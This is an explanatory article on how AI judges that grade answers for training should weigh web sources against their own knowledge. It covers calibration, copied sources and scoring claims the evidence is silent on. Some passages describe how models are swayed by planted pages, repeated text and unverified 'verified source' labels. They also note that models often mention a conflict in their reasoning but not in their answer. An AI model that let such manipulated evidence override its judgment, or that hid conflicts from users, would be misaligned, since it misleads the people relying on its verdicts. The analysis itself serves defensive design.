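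One pair of responses concerned Tsutomu Seki, whom the contradicting sentence described as a politician. Both times, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled that he was a Japanese astronomer who helped discover a comet and taught the guitar. It accepted "politician" when the sentence was presented as a new source, and rejected it when the prompt asked for the model's own knowledge. It rated its confidence at 4 both times. Its explanations were also nearly the same, so reading them would not have helped either.

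The odds rule also requires the judge to give these ratings before it sees the evidence. A rating given afterwards may already reflect the page, so multiplying it by the likelihood ratio could count the page twice. The developer should therefore ask for the answer and the confidence in a separate call that doesn't include the page.

The judge's stated confidence then needs correcting. The developer can ask the judge a few hundred questions with known answers, group them by the confidence it states, and replace each stated figure with the share it got right. The developer has to do this separately for each kind of question. For facts that change, the known answers must be current, because a judge's confidence in a fact doesn't fade as the fact ages. Suppose a third of the mayors in the sample have left office since the judge's training data ended. A judge with a perfect memory would be right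 about the other two-thirds, so the odds that its answer is right are 2 to 1. A single contradicting page that is 90% reliable should lower that probability from 67% to 18%.

### When the judge and the source share their errors

The odds rule also assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the source's. They may not be, because the judge may have learned its answer from the same page the search returns, or from an article that page repeats.

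Suppose that in the example of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the judge and the source are both wrong on 30 instead of 5, while their overall accuracies stay at 90% and 95%. They now disagree on 90 questions, and the source is right on 70 of them, or 78%. Shared errors therefore strengthen the case for following the more reliable side in a conflict. But they also raise the error rate when the two agree, from 0.6% to 3.3%, and a judge that treated the page as independent confirmation would still be more than 99% sure of those answers. Developers rarely know which pages a judge was trained on, so it is safer to let a confirming page raise the judge's confidence by less than the formula allows, particularly if the page is older than the judge.

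### What earlier models did with a contradicting document

Experiments on question answering show what a model does with a conflict when nobody gives it a rule.

Early studies suggested that models usually keep their own answer when a passage contradicts it. Researchers made the contradicting passages by replacing one name in a text that supported the model's answer, so a passage could call London the capital of the United States and still place the Washington Monument there. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that models mostly ignored such passages. But when ChatGPT wrote a coherent passage supporting the same false answer, most models adopted that answer. Given two coherent passages supporting the false answer and none supporting its own, GPT-4 chose its own answer over the false one only 8.9% of the time.

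When given one passage supporting its own answer and one contradicting it, GPT-4 chose its own answer 65.4% of the time. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but under the odds rule it need not be. Two equally reliable opposing passages multiply the odds by 9 and by 1/9, which leaves them unchanged, so the model should stay with whichever answer it already thought more probable. The preference becomes a bias if the contradicting passage is clearly better.

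ClashEval tested whether models can tell a right document from a wrong one. After the questions without documents, Wu and colleagues showed each model a text containing the answer, either intact or altered. They multiplied doses and records by factors between 0.1 and 10, moved dates by up to a century, and changed names slightly or absurdly. The results separate two cases, one in which only the model's own answer was right and one in which only the document was:

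| Model | Follows the document when only its own answer is right | Follows the document when only the document is right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

Claude Opus rejected far more wrong documents than GPT-4o and accepted right ones just as often, so it was telling them apart rather than rejecting documents more often in general. The figures for wrong documents overstate the harm in ordinary use, because ClashEval has a much higher proportion of altered documents than a normal search would return. If 95% of the pages a search returns are right, a model that usually follows them will usually be right.

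Models adopted a document's value less often the further it was from the truth. GPT-4o, asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine, answered 20 mg from memory, but the true figure is 30 mg. It rejected documents that gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but accepted one that gave 45 mg. The odds rule supports this tendency, because an absurd value is improbable before anyone reads the document. It also means that models are most likely to accept errors close to the true value, which are hard to notice.

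Models also followed the document less often when they had been surer of their own answer, but the effect was weak. When the probability a model gave its own answer was 10 percentage points higher, it followed the document 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject. By comparison, under the odds rule, if a source is right 90% of the time and the model goes from 50% to 95% sure of its own answer, the chance that the source is right falls from 90% to 32%.

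Wu and colleagues tried a simple fix. They had the model answer with and without the document, then kept the answer with the higher token probability. Answers given with a document nearly always have high probabilities, so a second version compared percentiles, ranking each answer's probability against those of other answers given under the same condition. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. The model wrongly adopted the document about a third as often as before, but wrongly kept its own answer about four times as often, from a low base. The method uses no information about the source, so a version that did might be more accurate.

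Documents written or altered to deceive are an unusual test. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) took questions that models had answered wrongly from memory and supplied genuine documents containing the right answer. The models they report in most detail kept their wrong answer in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. Much more often, about a fifth of the time, they replaced it with a different wrong answer. Because every document was right, the study can't show whether the models would have resisted a wrong one.

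Kortukov and colleagues also found that a model was more likely to keep its wrong answer if that answer appeared somewhere in the document. This matters for a judge because reports of a change usually mention what was true before. An article announcing that Novak has succeeded Olsen contains the name Olsen, and a judge that already favours Olsen may take that mention as support.

### Newer models follow the instruction more than the evidence

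Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and people. A single sentence asserting a wrong answer was enough to change nearly everything:

| What the model was asked to do | GPT-5.5 gives the false answer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer after reading the sentence | 98.4% | 99.1% |
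| Answer again after giving its own answer and then reading the sentence | 84.0% | 85.1% |
| Use its own knowledge, with a warning that the document may contain errors | 6.1% | 7.6% |

How well known the fact was made almost no difference in the first row, but in the second, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer for 94.6% of obscure subjects and 71.0% of famous ones. The sentence had no author, date or publisher, so nobody can say what the correct rate would have been. But the rate ranged from 98% to 6% depending on the instruction, which suggests that the model mostly followed the instruction and did little weighing of its own belief against the sentence. The open-weight models in the study followed instructions less reliably. DeepSeek V3 still gave the false answer 71% of the time when told to use its own knowledge.

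Longer and more plausible text is harder for a model to ignore. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to use its own knowledge, its accuracy was 71.8% with an implausible passage and less than half that with a plausible one. Their questions came from collections in which more than one answer has some support, so the model's belief may have been weaker to begin with.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested strong beliefs by using only health, economics and psychology questions that all five of their models repeatedly answered correctly. They then gave the models an encyclopedia-style article arguing for a wrong option. The models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, adopted the wrong option in most cases. They did the same on one of two older test sets and resisted mainly on the other, FaithEval, whose false claims are easier to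 spot.

Following an encyclopedia article can be reasonable, since real ones are usually right. More worryingly, only about a third of the responses mentioned any conflict. When the same researchers embedded false documents in realistic writing tasks, the models flagged nearly all the least plausible ones but about a quarter of the most plausible. Gemini and the two open-weight models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the text for the user. A developer therefore can't rely on the written verdict to show when a judge has given up its own belief.

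Asking the judge directly whether a passage conflicts with what it knows may not be enough either. When Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 this in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, it recognised 14.4% of the conflicts, or 63.9% when it reasoned step by step first. Newer models would probably do better, but comparing two answers obtained separately avoids the problem.

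A model can also rely more on its memory when the question contains a picture. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave models a false statement about an artwork and asked who made it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered from memory 4% of the time when the question named the work and 52% when the question showed an image of it. Most of the other models had similar gaps on some kinds of question. Calibration figures from written questions therefore may not apply to a judge that grades answers about images.

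### Does a search make the judge more accurate?

Real judges sometimes become less accurate when they look at more evidence, but a judge that followed the odds rule with accurate figures could not, on average. An uninformative page has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it would leave that judge's odds unchanged.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces RewardAgent, a system that finds the facts on which two answers differ and checks them using either the model's own knowledge or Google. It was tested on the knowledge questions of JudgeBench, a benchmark where the judge must pick the correct one of two answers. The version built on GPT-4o mini scored 68.2% from its own knowledge and 60.7% with search. The version built on the small Llama 3 scored 52.9% from its own knowledge and 55.2% with search, both hardly better than guessing. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, search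 lowered the scores of both versions.

Peng and colleagues suspect that the search results contained noise or irrelevant material. Noise can be only part of the explanation, because it does harm only if the judge gives it too much weight. The loss is also less certain than it looks, because it comes to about a dozen verdicts on the 154 pairs in this part of JudgeBench. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that running a fact-checking system a second time changed its accuracy by two to five points.

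Search did improve a later judge's scores. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested judges on pairs of long factual answers, one of which contained errors that the researchers had inserted. Their system splits each answer into single facts, checks each fact by web search and passes the findings to the judge. When the prompt simply asked for the better text, search raised GPT-4o's score from 63% to 81%. When a fuller prompt had the judge write its own answer first, it scored 78% without search and 80% with it. The judge could therefore get most of the apparent benefit of search from its own memory when the prompt made it use that memory.

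The original answers in that test came from GPT-4o mini, so they largely concerned things that models of that generation knew. Search helps more when the judge's knowledge is out of date. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), models checked claims about facts that change, such as company revenues and whether a person is still alive, and search raised their accuracy by 27 to 42 points, depending on the model. How the model read the results also mattered. When open-weight models answered questions about sports from the short previews on the results page, 20.2% of the answers were out of date, compared with 1 of 48 when they cited a page they had opened.

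Search didn't help in law, where the question is often which of many similar precedents applies. *CaseFacts* (2026) found that open web search lowered the accuracy of verdicts on legal claims from 60.0% to 57.4%, and suggested that noisy or only loosely relevant results were the reason. The drop could be chance, but there is no sign of a gain. Searching again rarely makes up for a poor first result. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, follow-up searches completed the missing evidence for at most three claims per dataset.

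Unlike the results of a noisy search, the output of a correct program is almost always right. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to write and run code while grading. It beat strong text-only judges by up to 7.7% at choosing between two answers. Part of the gain may come from the training, which taught the judge when to use the tool as well as how.

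A search is worth running when the pages are more reliable than the judge. They usually are for facts that change, such as officeholders, prices and records, but often aren't for settled knowledge that the judge has learned well. The developer can check this for each kind of question by having the judge grade a few hundred answers with known verdicts, both with and without search. Each condition needs at least two runs because accuracy can vary so much between identical runs.

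### Let code do the weighing

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, the newer models gave the document's answer almost every time when told to use only the document, and the best of them usually answered from their own knowledge when told to use only that. These two tasks supply the inputs to the odds rule. The models were unreliable when they had to combine the document with their own knowledge without being told how.

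This suggests dividing the work between two calls to the judge and ordinary code. In the first call, the judge answers the question without seeing the page and states its confidence. In the second, it reports what the page asserts. The code then looks up how often the judge is right at that level of confidence and how often this kind of source is right, and does the multiplication. None of these studies tried this arrangement on a judge, so a developer should compare it with just showing the judge the page. The arrangement's errors would at least be easy to trace, since each number comes from a table that somebody can correct.

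When the answer is a name, the code needs three weights instead of two. Let p be the judge's corrected confidence and r the source's reliability, and suppose that both spread their errors thinly over many names. The weights are

- the judge's answer: p × (1 − r)
- the page's answer: (1 − p) × r
- all other names together: (1 − p) × (1 − r)

and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities. With p at 75% and r at 90%, Pereira gets 69%, Olsen 23% and everybody else 8%. The generator's answer was Novak, which is correct, and it has to share that 8% with every other name in the city. The calculation is sound and the verdict is wrong, because the only evidence it had was a false page. To rescue Novak, the judge needs a second source.

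## Weight several sources by their reliability

Suppose the judge searches again and finds two more sources. One is a second page that names Pereira, and the other is the election authority's register, which names Novak. The register may be far more reliable than either page, and the second page may have copied the first. If the judge only counted sources, it would ignore both possibilities and choose Pereira by two to one.

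The damage from copying is easiest to calculate for a yes-or-no claim. Under the odds rule, a contradiction from one source that is right 90% of the time lowered the judge's confidence from 95% to 68%. A second source that is equally reliable and independent multiplies the odds by 1/9 again:

19 × 1/9 × 1/9 = 19/81

That is a probability of 19%. If the second page is a copy, it would repeat the first whether the claim was true or false, so the confidence stays at 68%. The judge should reject the claim at 19% and accept it at 68%, although it reads the same words in both cases.

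When the answer is a name, agreement is even stronger evidence, because independent sources that are wrong rarely give the same wrong name. Suppose there are ten possible wrong names, and the judge's own answer, Olsen, has a 75% chance of being right. The register, which is right 99% of the time, names Novak, and a web page that is right 90% of the time names Pereira. Novak then has an 89% chance of being right. If a second, equally reliable page also names Pereira and the judge counts the two pages as independent, Pereira has an 89% chance instead.

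### Check that the sources really disagree

Two pages that name different mayors can both be right if they describe different years or two towns with the same name. *ConflictRAG* (2026) gives the example of a vitamin D search that returns two recommended intakes, 400 units from 2010 and 600 to 800 units from 2020.

Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Who*, tested models on 5,152 questions about people and things that share a name, such as George Washington the president, the inventor and the jazz trombonist. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B answered 95.9% correctly when it saw one page at a time. When it saw all the pages together and had to give every answer, it got 28.2% right, often because it answered for only one person. A judge should therefore note which person and date each page describes before weighing the pages. Otherwise it will mark down an accurate page for contradicting a page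 about someone else.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

The calculations so far assume that the developer knows how often each source is right. Truth discovery is a family of methods that estimate this from the sources' answers alone. Dawid and Skene published an early version in 1979. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, describe one that works as follows:

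1. Assume that all sources are equally accurate.
2. Use those accuracies to calculate how probable each answer is.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the accuracies settle.

In step 2, a source with accuracy A gets the weight

n × A / (1 − A)

where n is the number of possible wrong answers. The weights of sources that agree are multiplied together, an answer that nobody gave has a weight of 1, and dividing by the total turns the weights into probabilities.

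Here are three sources on the mayors of four cities. The Gazette is right every time, but the algorithm doesn't know that.

| City | Gazette | Herald | Blog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Novak | Novak | Pereira |
| 2 | Berg | Lund | Berg |
| 3 | Costa | Costa | Silva |
| 4 | Adler | Weiss | Roth |

A simple vote settles three cities and leaves a three-way tie in the fourth. Let the algorithm start with an accuracy of 80% for everyone and ten possible wrong names, so each source has a weight of 40. In city 1, Novak gets 40 × 40 = 1,600, Pereira gets 40 and the nine other names get 1 each, which makes Novak 97% probable. In city 4, each of the three names gets 31%. The Gazette's new accuracy is the average of 97, 97, 97 and 31, or 81%. The Herald and the Blog fall much lower because the others outvoted them, and this breaks the tie:

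| Round | Gazette | Herald | Blog | Probability of Adler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 31% |
| 2 | 81% | 57% | 33% | 61% |
| 3 | 87% | 55% | 25% | 73% |
| 4 | 90% | 54% | 24% | 80% |

The true accuracies are 100%, 50% and 25%, so the estimates are already good. But if the loop keeps running, the Gazette's estimated accuracy approaches 100%, and a source with that estimate outvotes any number of others. Four questions are too few to justify that certainty. A developer needs a few hundred questions and a ceiling on the estimates.

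### How copies defeat the method

If two more websites copy the Blog, Pereira, Silva and Roth each have three votes, and the Blog's answer wins in every city. After one round, the algorithm rates the Blog and its copies 99% accurate, the Gazette 26% and the Herald 1%. A simple vote would get the same three cities wrong, but truth discovery also saves the false ratings and applies them to the next question.

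Dong and colleagues use shared mistakes to detect when one source copies another, because accurate sources agree on true answers without copying, while independent sources seldom make the same error. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, each question has ten possible wrong answers, and a copier takes 80% of its answers from the other source. Under Dong and colleagues' formulas, each shared true answer multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared false answer multiplies them by 40, and each disagreement divides them by five.

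The algorithm has to look for copies from the first round. Once the Blog and its copies have won the vote, it treats their shared mistakes as truths, so those mistakes no longer count as evidence of copying. Copying can also be indirect. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes chains of copiers and groups of sites that all copy from one original.

Dong and colleagues tested their method on 877 online bookstores that listed the authors of 1,263 computer science books. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books:

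| Method | Books with the right authors |
|---|---|
| Count the listings | 71% |
| Weight stores by estimated accuracy | 79% |
| Discount copies | 83% |
| Do both | 87% |

With 100 books, the difference between 79% and 83% could be chance. The gain from doing both is well supported. The combined method and the simple count differed on 143 books in the whole collection, and the combined method was right on 119 of them and the count on 15. Being copied a lot was no sign of quality, since a vote among only the ten most copied stores got 58% right.

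The same problem arises when a developer combines verdicts from several language models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that the classical methods assume independent errors, but these judges share training data and often belong to the same model family. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), seven judges from seven families were equivalent to about 1.9 independent votes. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on one set of sentence pairs, slightly below the 72.0% for a plain majority vote. Better weights don't remove an error that all the judges share. *AGORA* (2026), which introduces another such method, acknowledges that its results inherit any bias common to all its judges.

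### Retrieval systems that use reliability

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) built the loop into RA-RAG, a system in which a language model answers from retrieved documents. The model answers each question once per source, using only that source's documents. A second program replaces any answer the documents don't support with "I don't know", and a third groups answers that mean the same thing. The system then chooses among the answers by weighted vote. A source's weight is N × w − 1, where N is the number of sources and w is the share of its earlier answers that matched the winning answer.

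One question was when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* would start. Of six sources, two gave November 2018, one gave the correct answer, November 2017, and three gave no answer. RA-RAG had estimated the reliability of the first two at 26% and 32% and that of the third at 89%, so the correct answer beat the majority's by a weight of 4.3 to 1.5.

Hwang and colleagues simulated sources of varying reliability, used 200 questions to estimate the weights and tested RA-RAG on 1,400 others. It beat a majority vote and ordinary retrieval, and its advantage grew with the number of sources. The majority vote broke down once more than four of the nine sources were mostly false, while RA-RAG remained much more accurate. With 1,000 sources, consulting only the four most reliable ones with relevant information cut the text processed by 99.1% and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to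 76.8%. But RA-RAG has no step for detecting copies, so a group like the Blog and its mirrors could still determine its answer.

They also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a news account on X by checking their claims against Google News. The estimates were 17.5%, 53.9% and 66.0%, which are close enough to the 16.5%, 60.6% and 73.8% that human fact-checkers found to be useful. The verdicts on single posts were less impressive. For the news account they were 79.5% accurate, and calling every post true would have scored 73.8%. Hwang and colleagues add that the method works less well on specialised topics, where there are few other sources to check against.

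A simpler system assigns the weights by hand. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiplied each document's relevance score by a fixed number for its type of source. On 120 health documents, this raised precision among the top five results from 0.48 to 0.72. The test favoured this method because the documents' labels already identified the unreliable sources.

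Asking a model to judge how trustworthy its documents are helps less. In *ConflictScore* (2026), the model did this before rewriting its answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and the score rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

### Which sources models prefer without instructions

A developer who pastes all the pages into the prompt relies on whatever preferences among sources the judge already has. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) measured these preferences with invented facts, so that no model could answer from memory. The researchers made 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, places and products. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers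 changed. They presented every pair in both orders to 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

The combined ranking put government agencies first and newspapers second, followed by private individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All of them favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

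Repetition overturned this ranking. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a contradicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways:

| How the social media claim appears | Average shift from repetition or majority, in points | Source the models then prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own table | 33.9 | social media |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 30.0 | social media |
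| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.2 | government |

The models responded mainly to repeated text. Showing one account's table twice moved them almost as much as adding a second account did, even though the repeat added no evidence. Naming two accounts above one table hardly moved them, even though it added a source. A web page and its copies would therefore sway them even if every copy named the original.

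Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Training worked better, though Schuster and colleagues tried it on only one small model. They trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this cut the repetition effect by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference. For a judge, an easier remedy is to list each claim once with its sources beside it, as in the table's last row.

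Preferring a registry to a stranger is also much easier than telling a good newspaper from a bad one. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder task with 132 news outlets whose reliability other researchers had rated. Thirteen models answered a question with a number, were shown a different number attributed to one of the outlets, and answered again. Given two outlets of different reliability, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable one 51% to 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. An outlet's popularity had about twice the effect of its reliability, though both effects were tiny. Larger and newer models, including GPT-5, did no better.

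Part of the problem was that the models didn't use their ability to rate outlets. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them to rate an outlet before answering, the ratings correlated with the experts' scores at 0.41. The size of the models' revisions correlated with their own ratings at 0.46, so even then the revisions only loosely followed the ratings.

### Wording and order

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), an early study with real web pages on disputed questions, found that models were persuaded by relevance. Adding a line that said the text was about the question made a page noticeably more persuasive. Scientific references and a confident tone had no effect on persuasiveness or a slightly negative one.

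Later models do respond to signs of authority. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a note saying that "the verified source" gave a certain wrong answer. The note offered no proof of verification, yet it overturned 45% to 88% of previously correct answers in seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4. In the five open-weight models, a hedged note overturned fewer.

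A description of methods has a similar effect. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a work discussion in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. An estimate gained influence when its source described a plausible method, and gained more when the source included statistics. Impossible statistics, such as a margin of error dozens of times too narrow for the sample, added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Every model nearly always identified that flaw when it saw the claim alone. A prompt listing the exact checks didn't solve the problem, because the models that trusted the impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less.

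The order of the documents matters too. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven models on 5,781 sets of conflicting evidence and found a bias towards whatever came first. When the small Llama 3.1 summarised documents about different things with the same name, the first document accounted for 69% of the evidence's influence on the summary, although there were about three documents on average. Shuffling them didn't help, since some document always comes first. Adjusting the model's internal activations raised Llama's accuracy on conflicts over dates from 19.5% to 38.7%, but barely changed the result for GPT-OSS-20B, which started at 63.2%. The direction of the bias may also vary, since Triedman and Shmatikov cite earlier work in which larger models favoured later evidence.

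On questions of opinion, a single document can be enough to change a model's stance. Triedman and Shmatikov gave the largest Llama 3.1 only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, and it opposed the law every time. After they added one argument in favour, it opposed the law 6.7% of the time. For eight of their nine models, a single dissenting argument moved the stance by more than 50 points on at least one issue. On other issues, even one-sided arguments changed nothing. If a judge grades essays on such topics with search results in its prompt, the grade can depend on whether the search happened to return one more article.

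These findings are another reason to have code weigh the sources, as with a single page. The judge reads each page in a separate call, and the code groups copies before combining the answers, so order and repetition don't affect the result. The judge may still misread a page, but calling a page "verified" no longer gives it extra weight.

### Should official sources always rank highest?

Someone has to choose the weights in the table. Models already tend to rank government sources first and social media last. Schuster and colleagues argue against building any such fixed order into a model, because institutions can be captured by the interests they regulate and can drown out people who know more about their own situation. They also cite a 1951 experiment in which American readers found the physicist Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, whereas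 a rule that ranks newspapers above individuals would wrongly favor *Pravda*.

Official sources can also be honest but out of date. For some weeks after the election, the register still lists Olsen. Suppose the register is right 99% of the time on average, and a local newspaper that names Novak is right 95% of the time. Leaving aside the judge's own belief, Olsen is then 83% probable. If the judge grades by that result, every correct "Novak" scores zero, and training teaches the generator to repeat the outdated record.

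The judge can fix this by estimating each source's reliability separately for each topic and period. If the register is right only 70% of the time in the first two months after an election, the same calculation gives Novak a probability of 85%. The register's reliability stays at 99% for the rest of the term. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) draws a similar distinction between systems like RA-RAG, which give each source one reliability score, and methods that learn which source to trust for which question.

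Measuring reliability in finer categories takes more data. Ashkinaze and colleagues note that nobody has large-scale reliability figures by source and topic, so a developer has to collect them for the subjects the judge will grade. With 50 known answers in a category, a measured reliability of 90% has a margin of error of about eight points. A sensible compromise is to start from the source's overall figure and adjust it for each category only as answers accumulate.

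The objection also applies to truth discovery, which rewards agreement. A small outlet that is the only one to report an official error looks unreliable until others report it too. Treating dependent sources as one helps, since twenty newspapers quoting the same press release then count only once. The developer should also check some answers against later evidence, such as a corrected register or a court ruling.

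Publishing the weights lets outsiders see that the register is rated 70% in the weeks after an election and dispute the figure with examples. It also shows anyone who wants to plant a page which websites to target, but I think openness is worth that risk when the scores train a widely used model. When a source can't be checked against others, as when a government is the only source for its own prison statistics, no algorithm can estimate its reliability from the data. The developer then has to choose a number, and the published table should mark it as a choice.

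## Score claims on which the evidence is silent

A judge can weigh a source only if the source bears on the claim. The article about the city's new bridge never mentions a mayor, so it gives the judge no reason to reconsider the answer "Novak". A report on the new mayor's first hundred days that never mentioned Novak would be evidence against that answer, because such a report should name Novak if the answer is right.

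### How much silence should change a belief

The odds rule covers this case too. Let c be the share of true claims that a certain kind of evidence confirms, and d the share of false claims that it refutes. If the evidence never confirms a false claim or refutes a true one, then

likelihood ratio of silence = (1 − c) / (1 − d)

Suppose the judge is 80% sure of a claim, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the evidence would confirm 90% of true claims and refute 50% of false ones, it is silent on 10% of true claims and 50% of false ones. Silence therefore multiplies the odds by 0.2 (10% divided by 50%), which lowers them to 0.8 to 1, and the judge should now be 44% sure. If the evidence would instead confirm 20% of true claims and refute 10% of false ones, silence is about as common for true claims (80%) as for false ones (90%), and the judge's confidence should fall only to 78%.

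The rates in this table are illustrative, and the belief starts at 80% in every row:

| Evidence | Confirms a true claim | Refutes a false claim | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive of the local newspaper | 90% | 50% | 44% |
| Web search about a small town | 20% | 10% | 78% |
| List of past mayors that omits one in ten | 90% | 0% | 29% |
| Reference work that settles nearly everything | 90% | 90% | 80% |
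| News reports, for the claim that the mayor has no criminal record | 10% | 60% | 90% |

Silence greatly lowers confidence in a claim only where coverage is good, and even then it doesn't always. The reference work in the fourth row is seldom silent, and when it is, the claim is as likely to be true as before. In the last row, silence supports the claim, because newspapers would report a mayor's conviction but rarely report that a mayor has never been convicted of anything.

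The list of mayors shows that silence and contradiction differ only in degree. As the list approaches completeness, the ratio for a missing name approaches zero, and the name's absence contradicts the claim more strongly.

To measure both rates, a developer can collect a few hundred claims known to be true, make a false version of each by changing the name or number, run all of them through the search that the judge will use, and count how often the judge finds support or a contradiction. As with reliability, the developer needs separate figures for each subject and period.

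### Four conventions for a silent claim

Most rewards skip this calculation and give silent claims a fixed treatment. Published designs have settled on four, and they differ a good deal.

The first approach counts a claim as a failure when the evidence is silent on it. *VERISCORE* (2024) introduced a metric, VeriScore, that extracts the checkable claims from a long answer, searches for evidence on each one and uses a language model to judge whether the evidence supports it. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) gives VeriScore's formula for factuality as the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. A true claim that the search failed to cover therefore lowers the score as much as a false one.

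*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) introduces a binary retrieval-augmented reward. A language model compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages and gives 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise. The prompt tells the model to give 1 when the answer contains information that the pages lack but don't contradict. This standard is weaker than the paper's own definition of a correct answer, which requires evidence for everything in it.

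Chen and colleagues did add a coverage condition. They collected pages for each training prompt in advance and discarded prompts with fewer than three. Counting pages is a crude test, since any three articles about the bridge would pass. They also searched using the response stored with each prompt, so the pages may well not cover a topic that the generator raises but the stored response didn't.

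In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compute a step-wise factuality reward by scoring each sentence of a model's reasoning +1 if the evidence implies it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. They add the average score to the reward for the final answer. They include the zero because reasoning contains filler such as "Wait" and "Aha", which no evidence could confirm. But an invented fact also scores 0 if the evidence doesn't cover it.

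The fourth convention comes from ReVeR, a reward model described in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026). ReVeR grades an answer against a list of criteria, some of which are hard rules, such as a word limit. A hard rule scores 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if the answer doesn't or the evidence is insufficient. The evidence is the judge's own reading of the answer or the output of a program it runs, such as a word count, so it should rarely be insufficient. The judge may also run up to three programs in case one fails. Scoring 0 is reasonable in that setting, but it would be severe if the evidence were web pages. ReVeR adds less than one point for all other qualities together, so they could not make up for one hard rule that the pages don't cover.

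To compare the four, take an answer that makes ten factual claims, of which the evidence supports seven. The other three are either silent or contradicted:

| Convention | Reward | Three silent | Three contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence fails | VeriScore's factuality measure | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Silence passes | Binary retrieval-augmented reward | 1 | 0 |
| Silence scores zero | Step-wise factuality reward | 0.7 | 0.4 |
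| Insufficient evidence fails a hard rule | ReVeR, if each claim were a hard rule | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The zero in the third row still lowers the score. Li and Ng divide by the number of sentences, so three sentences on which the evidence is silent reduce the average from 1 to 0.7, as they would in VeriScore. Unlike VeriScore, Li and Ng penalize a contradiction more than silence. To make silence neutral, the developer would have to leave silent claims out of the count, and a generator could then add any number of uncheckable claims without lowering its score.

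In training, the choice matters only when the evidence covers some answers to a question better than others. Suppose one answer adds Novak's party, which is in the retrieved pages, and another adds Novak's birthplace, which isn't. VeriScore gives the first answer a higher score, while the binary reward gives both the same score.

None of these conventions uses the probability that a claim is true when the evidence is silent on it. Failing the claim treats that probability as zero, and passing it treats it as 100%. A pass is much closer for a claim that is still 78% probable after a thin search, but neither score is close for a claim at 44%. A developer who has measured coverage can have the code use the calculated probability as the claim's score. Without those measurements, it makes sense to fail claims on which the evidence is silent only in subjects where the search nearly always finds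 something about true claims.

### The choice of sources can outweigh the training

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tests five methods of training models to make fewer false statements, and incidentally shows how much of a factuality score comes from the evidence's coverage. The researchers used VeriScore with web search to score biographies the models wrote, then checked the same claims against the Wikipedia article on each person.

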